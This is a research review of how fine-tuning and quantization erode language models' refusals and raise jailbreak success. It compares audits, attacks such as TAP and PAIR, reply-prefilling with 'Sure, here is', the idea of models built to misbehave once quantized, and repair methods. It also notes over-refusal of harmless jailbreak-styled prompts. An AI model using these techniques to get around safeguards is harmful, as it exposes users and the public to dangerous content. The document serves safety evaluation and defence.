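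In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that training on harmful examples made safety-trained models more willing to help with harmful requests, and that training on harmless examples could do so too. Their result is the main reason to think that fine-tuning does damage safety. Kumar and colleagues cite the finding as covering 11 categories of harm. The September fine-tunes therefore can't be assumed safe just because their training data was harmless, though the result doesn't show how much safety any particular fine-tune lost.

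The choice of harmless fine-tuning data seems to affect a model's safeguards. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) compares several specialist datasets and identifies the prompts' length, emotional tone and variety of vocabulary as influences. It suggests filtering datasets for such features before training. But datasets whose prompts differ in length usually differ in many other ways, so showing that length itself does the harm would require an experiment that changed only the length.

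### Why refusals might disappear

Kumar and colleagues suggested that catastrophic forgetting might explain why fine-tuning makes models more vulnerable, but they didn't test this. In September 2024, the survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* nonetheless described their work as indicating that fine-tuning can increase vulnerability "due to phenomena like catastrophic forgetting".

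In Han and Takahashi's panel, the five models that weren't trained from the base model lost an average of 7.6 points on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and only 0.9 on safety. This doesn't fit very well with the idea that forgetting fully explains the loss of safety and that refusals are the easiest thing to forget, because we would then expect fine-tuned models to lose safety before they lost much else. Some of the larger loss may come from models failing to give answers in the expected form, but refusals don't look unusually fragile, at least in these five models.

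Another explanation concerns the opening words of a reply. A language model chooses each word in the light of the words before it, so the probability of a whole reply is a product:

P(reply) = P(word 1 | prompt) × P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × P(word 3 | prompt, words 1–2) × …

A reply that begins "I can't help with" will usually continue as a refusal. Safety training could therefore prevent harmful answers mainly by making such openings likely, while leaving the model able to continue a harmful answer once it has started one. If a model began 99% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal and fine-tuning cut this to 70%, harmful answers could rise from 1% to 30% of those replies, even with no change in how the model continues after the opening. Fine-tuning on database queries or cheerful answers could easily have this effect, because none of the example replies begins with a refusal.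 Han and Takahashi, reviewing earlier research, write that this reliance on the opening words "helps explain" why fine-tuning makes models easier to jailbreak.

It might even explain why llama-3-sqlcoder-8b kept most of its resistance. Defog recommends a prompt that already contains the start of the model's answer, a sentence introducing the database query. If Defog trained the model in the same format, the training would not have changed how the model begins an ordinary reply. This is speculation about one model, but someone could test it by fine-tuning the same model with and without that opening.

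A third idea treats a model's weights as coordinates, so that each model is a point in a space with billions of dimensions. A safety-trained model would sit in a region, sometimes called a safety basin, where refusals survive. Changing the weights would do little harm while the model stays in this region, but a lot once it leaves. Cisco offers a similar explanation, that safety training steers a model away from harmful answers without deleting them, and that nothing guarantees the steering will survive when the weights change.

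If the idea is right, models farther from their parent should tend to be less safe. The five closer relatives in Han and Takahashi's panel show no such pattern. The model that moved 1.3% lost 5.7 points, while the one that moved 2.4% became safer. This is weak evidence against the idea, because there are only five models and the distance was measured over one block of weights. The direction of movement may also matter more than the distance, since a model could move far and stay inside the basin, or leave it after a short move.

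Han and Takahashi also estimated a "refusal direction" in each model by subtracting its average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. In most of the small models they checked, the changes from fine-tuning aligned with this direction no better than random changes would. The size of the shift in the direction itself was also a poor guide to the overall deterioration across safety, refusals of harmless requests and general ability. So no quick inspection of the weights can replace testing the model.

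### Keeping or restoring refusals

The obvious precaution is to mix safety examples into the training data. Adding harmful requests, with refusals as the example replies, gives the loss a second term:

total loss = loss on the task examples + loss on the safety examples

The safety term penalizes a model that stops refusing. Kumar and colleagues, citing Qi and colleagues, write that this makes the increase in vulnerability smaller but doesn't remove it. One limit is that the term covers only the requests in the dataset, and a jailbreak is designed to look different from those requests.

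A small amount of safety data is a poor substitute for a company's full safety training. The developer of Aegis-SFT-DPO trained the Llama-3.2-1B base model on 500 examples from a safety dataset, which took under an hour on a free machine. The trained model was 3.3 points safer than the base model, while Meta's own instruct model was 17.5 points safer than the base. This is evidence from only one model, and keeping a model's existing refusals may take fewer examples than creating them.

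Han and Takahashi's repair needs no further training. They take the refusal direction *v* from the instruct model and adjust certain blocks of weights in the fine-tuned model:

new *W* = *W* + λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

The term *v*(*v*ᵀ*W*) is the part of the block's output that lies along *v*. With λ = 0.2, the setting used for the main small-model results, the adjustment makes that part 20% stronger and leaves the rest unchanged. Across the eight related Llama models, safety rose by an average of 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 originally lost, while acceptance of harmless requests fell by 2.1.

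But the gain depends heavily on the judge. Han and Takahashi rescored the replies with each of the three judges alone, after dropping two models whose results were unstable. There was a gain of 12.1 points with one judge and a loss of 0.1 with the other two. Han and Takahashi also didn't try attacks that adapt to the repaired model, such as TAP. For now, the repair is worth trying on a fine-tuned model whose training data nobody has, since it takes little effort, provided someone tests the model again afterwards.

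## Quantized models compared with their originals

Researchers usually know which model a quantized version was made from. They can download an instruct model, round its weights with a single command and give the same prompts to both versions. If both run in the same software with the same settings, any difference in their responses comes from the rounding.

Using the same prompts also makes the test more precise, because researchers can set aside every prompt on which the two copies behave alike:

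shift = (prompts only the quantized copy complied with − prompts only the original complied with) / all prompts

If 400 prompts are tried on both models, and 13 work only on the quantized copy and 54 only on the original, the success rate is about 10 points lower on the copy, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. The margin would be about 7 points if each model had received a different set of 400 prompts.

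The models in these tests were quantized by several methods. GGUF files come in levels such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit after the Q gives the approximate number of bits per weight. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most and rescales them before rounding so they lose less precision. GPTQ also uses sample text, and as it rounds some weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error.

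### Rounding without further training

*HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) was an early follow-up to the April version of the Enkrypt AI paper. It tested Vicuna-13B and an AWQ-quantized version of it on 56 harmful questions, first asked plainly and then with six kinds of jailbreak. The quantized model answered 45% of the plain questions and the original answered 34%, a difference of six questions. Most of the more elaborate jailbreaks worked less well on the quantized model.

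They also reused jailbreaks written for the original model against the quantized builds, and took the lower success rates as a sign of robustness. This is doubtful, because most of the apparent robustness came from using prompts tailored to a different model. PAIR, an automated attack much like TAP, succeeded on 95% of questions against the original and on 66% when its prompts were reused against the AWQ build. When PAIR wrote new prompts for that build, it succeeded on 86%.

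Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 quantized variants made with six methods and found that no method was consistently safest. In the first version of their paper, which covers four methods, the methods' safety ranking differs from model to model. They tested each model on 1,067 questions that a safe model might well refuse. A language model rated the replies, and its ratings matched those of human experts 92% of the time.

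| Build | Safe replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK, which leaves the most influential weights unrounded, produced the safest 4-bit version of Llama but the least safe 4-bit version of Mistral. AQLM and QUIP# both round weights in groups instead of one at a time, but AQLM's 2-bit version of Llama was safer than QUIP#'s 4-bit version. So the number of bits alone is a poor guide to safety, which also depends on the method and the model.

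Human experts also labelled some of the Llama replies. They found 7.4% of replies unsafe for the original model, 7.8% for the QUIK build and 13.5% for the 2-bit QUIP# build. Another 6.3% of the 2-bit build's replies were gibberish or repetition, so it had become less useful as well as less safe.

These tests were in English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) also tested Korean and Arabic and reported a larger loss of safety in those languages.

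### Good text, fewer refusals

People who make quantized builds usually check whether the text is still good. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether that check is enough to show that a build is still safe. It covers 51 combinations of model and format, from six models of up to about seven billion parameters. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original's or improved.

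The 12-to-68 range needs some care. According to *Technical Report 134 v3*, which covers the same experiments, the refusal rate comes from a program that looks for about 15 stock patterns of refusal. A model that declines in unusual words would seem to have stopped refusing. For one Mistral build, the program and Kadadekar's AI judge differed by 65 points. The judge's own figures are therefore a useful check:

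| Format | Largest change in judged refusals, in either direction |
|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 51.4 points |

At least some AWQ and GPTQ builds changed greatly by either measure. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies, and its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them. All the builds that the study classed as dangerous stayed in the same category under the second judge's labels.

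One possible reason is that AWQ and GPTQ are designed to preserve the model's behavior on a sample text, and if that text contains few harmful requests, nothing in the procedure specifically protects refusals. But the Llama-3.2-1B GPTQ build's quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusals fell by 68. Rounding weights shouldn't make a model write much better, so something else, perhaps the prompt format, may also have differed between the build and its baseline.

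Kadadekar's practical point holds whatever the cause, because these builds would have passed a quality check. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports the same problem when compression rounds a model's temporary record of the conversation rather than its weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 3%.

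### When quantization comes with fine-tuning

Some methods fine-tune a model during quantization to recover lost accuracy, which brings back the problem of training on data without refusals. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show how large this problem can be. They quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat with three such methods, using ten harmless examples in one version and ten harmful ones in another. Before quantization, the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests.

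| Method | 8-bit, harmless data | 4-bit, harmless data | 4-bit, harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 85.3% |

With harmless data, the 8-bit and 4-bit builds are almost equally unsafe. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights far less than rounding to 4, so the fine-tuning probably caused most of the loss of safety. Rounding seems to have a much larger effect below 4 bits, where AQLM's rate rose from 18.5% at 4 bits to 40.1% at 2.

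Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning, under six settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Attacks on the 4-bit Llama build succeeded 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points more often than attacks on the original under the same setting. For the 8-bit build, the increase was 3.4 to 15.9 points. The 8-bit result is the best evidence that even light rounding can weaken refusals, but it's strange that 8 bits did nearly as much harm as 4.

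Their repair treats the original model as a teacher. Both the original and the quantized build answer the same prompts, and further training makes the build prefer the original's answers. For each prompt, the training minimizes:

loss = −log σ(β × [log *r*(original's answer) − log *r*(build's answer)])

Here *r* is the probability that the repaired model gives an answer divided by the probability that the unrepaired build gives it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the original's answers become relatively more likely. To keep the build as useful as before, the method changes only the weights that seem most important for safety.

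The repair cut one 4-bit build's success rate from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours of processor time. Retraining all the weights cut the rate to 1.6% but took 2.1 hours. The extra safety training therefore accounts for the drop, while retraining only selected weights saves time.

*AQUA-LLM* (Gungor, Sood and colleagues, 2025) compared six small models in four states: original, quantized to 4 bits, fine-tuned on cybersecurity quizzes, and both quantized and fine-tuned. Attacks succeeded on average 52% of the time against the originals and 78% against the quantized models. The rate was 76% or 84% for fine-tuned models, depending on the quiz data, and 72% or 65% for models with both changes. Gungor and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning can restore a quantized model's robustness, although attacks still succeeded more often against the models with both changes than against the originals.

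These results are less reliable than those from audits that reuse the same prompts, because GPT-3.5 wrote new attacks for each version of each model. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5% to 80% after 4-bit quantization. When Kharinaev and colleagues tested the same model, the safety score of the worst 4-bit version fell by only about 9 points. Different attacks may explain some of this gap, but so may the way Gungor and colleagues ran the models.

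### Kaya's matched test

The most careful comparison so far is Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). Kaya ran three chat models of 3–4 billion parameters and most of their quantized builds in the same software on the same computer. The models always chose the most likely next word, so repeating a test gave the same text.

An 8-bit build of each model served as a control. Only 7% to 35% of its replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. But the changes went both ways and nearly cancelled out, so the net shift was about one point or less. A single reply that flips from refusal to compliance is therefore not evidence that quantization made a model less safe.

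In the first main test, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts. Llama-3.2-3B, the example from the start of the section, complied with 45.0% of them in its original form and 34.8% at 4 bits. 54 prompts worked only on the original and 13 only on the 4-bit build. If each of those 67 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in two million tries.

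The 4-bit build's refusals of *harmless* requests written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, although it refused plainly worded safe requests about as often as before. It had hardly become better at recognizing harm, and seems instead to have become more likely to refuse requests in that style. Kaya hadn't planned this comparison, and the increase is only 12 prompts out of 210, so this finding is less certain than the main result.

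The second test gave each model the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and checked whether the model continued it. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of 562 requests, up from 18.0% for the original. Llama-3.2-3B showed no change on this test. Its fall in compliance with the jailbreak prompts also disappeared when Kaya started its replies with "Sure, here is", so rounding had apparently changed how Llama begins a reply, which is where refusals are concentrated. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

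The same 4-bit method had moved the two models in opposite directions. Perhaps any disturbance of that size would move each model in the same direction as quantization had. To test this, Kaya calculated the rounding error *E*, the difference between each recovered weight and the original weight *W*, and built models with altered versions of *E*.

In the earlier rounding example, a weight of 0.13 became 0.14 at 4 bits. Reversing the error would make it about 0.12. Shuffling gives each weight the error of another weight in its group, and the random versions replace the errors with noise of the same overall size. Kaya also halved and doubled the real error.

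| Change to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, continued harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B, complied with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | +4.8 points | −10.7 points |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

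The six versions with shuffled or random errors shifted by close to zero on average in both models, and reversing the quantization error reversed the estimated shift. The direction of the shift therefore depended mostly on which errors fell on which weights, rather than on the weights being disturbed in general.

A simple approximation shows why this could happen. For a small error multiplied by *a*:

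change in compliance ≈ *a* × Σ (effect of weight *i* on compliance) × (error in weight *i*)

The sum runs over all the weights. Reversing the error makes *a* negative and flips the result, while doubling it roughly doubles the result. When the errors are random, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Kaya's figures fit this explanation fairly well, but the shuffled errors still made Llama less compliant by an average of nearly 5 points, about half the shift that the real errors caused. Some of Llama's change may therefore come from something coarser than the exact pattern of errors.

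The formula may also explain why audits disagree even about the same model. Each quantization method leaves its own pattern of errors, and Kaya found that the patterns left by AWQ and GPTQ had little in common with the pattern left by plain rounding. AWQ shifted Qwen2.5-3B about as much as plain rounding did but had no clear effect on Llama-3.2-3B. Q4_K_M shifted neither model. Kaya's GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often, whereas Kadadekar's GPTQ build of the same model refused direct requests 21 points less often. Attackers can also choose the errors, publishing a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it.

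The directions of Kaya's effects are more certain than their sizes. In the Qwen2.5-3B test, the shift was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels (range 6.0 to 33.4) but 6.2 by the AI judge's. Most replies were cut off at a limit of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the judge often passed replies that had just begun to comply when they were cut off. Kaya was the only human labeller and didn't label the Llama jailbreak replies, although a second AI judge also found a fall there. Kaya tested only three small models, so the results can't show how often 4-bit builds of larger models shift.

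### Which Enkrypt AI results survive

The September finding that 2-bit copies are easier to jailbreak is well supported. Kharinaev and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Kadadekar all found that models lost safety at 2 bits. The size of the loss varies widely. Kumar and colleagues reported rises of 22 to 42 points, while the AQLM build of Llama-3.1-8B lost only 4 points of safety. Someone with no other information should expect a 2-bit build to be less safe than its original.

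Kumar and colleagues' claim that 4-bit copies are more resistant is too general. It is quite believable for a single build, since their 4-bit Llama-3 scored 12 points below its original and Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B fell by a similar amount, but other 4-bit builds became less safe or barely changed. Kumar and colleagues also didn't test harmless prompts, so their more resistant copies may have refused more of those too.

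The large changes at 8 bits are the hardest to accept. In April, CodeLlama rose from 32% to 72%, and in September, Llama-3.1 fell by 26 points. But Kadadekar's Q8_0 builds changed by at most 2.6 points, and none of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) reports that 8-bit quantization maintained safety, while 4-bit weights tended to reduce it. Chen and colleagues found unusually large increases for 8-bit AWQ builds, but even these were less than half the size of CodeLlama's.

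TAP could have magnified a small real change, because it tries many prompts and needs only one success. If every prompt had the same independent chance of working and TAP sent 66 per request, raising that chance from 0.6% to 1.9% would lift the share of requests that succeeded from 32% to 72%. Tests with one fixed prompt per request could easily miss a change of that size. Even so, rounding to 8 bits would have roughly tripled each prompt's chance of success. The 8-bit copies of Llama2-7B and Mistral showed no comparable jump in the same tests.

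A difference in set-up seems a more likely explanation. Kaya sent the same input to the originals in two programs, one of them a common choice for GGUF files, and found no significant difference in compliance. That makes the way the software formatted the prompts a more likely cause than the software itself. Running CodeLlama and its 8-bit copy in one program with identical formatting would test this. Without that test, the jump from 32% to 72% is poor evidence that 8-bit quantization makes models easier to jailbreak.
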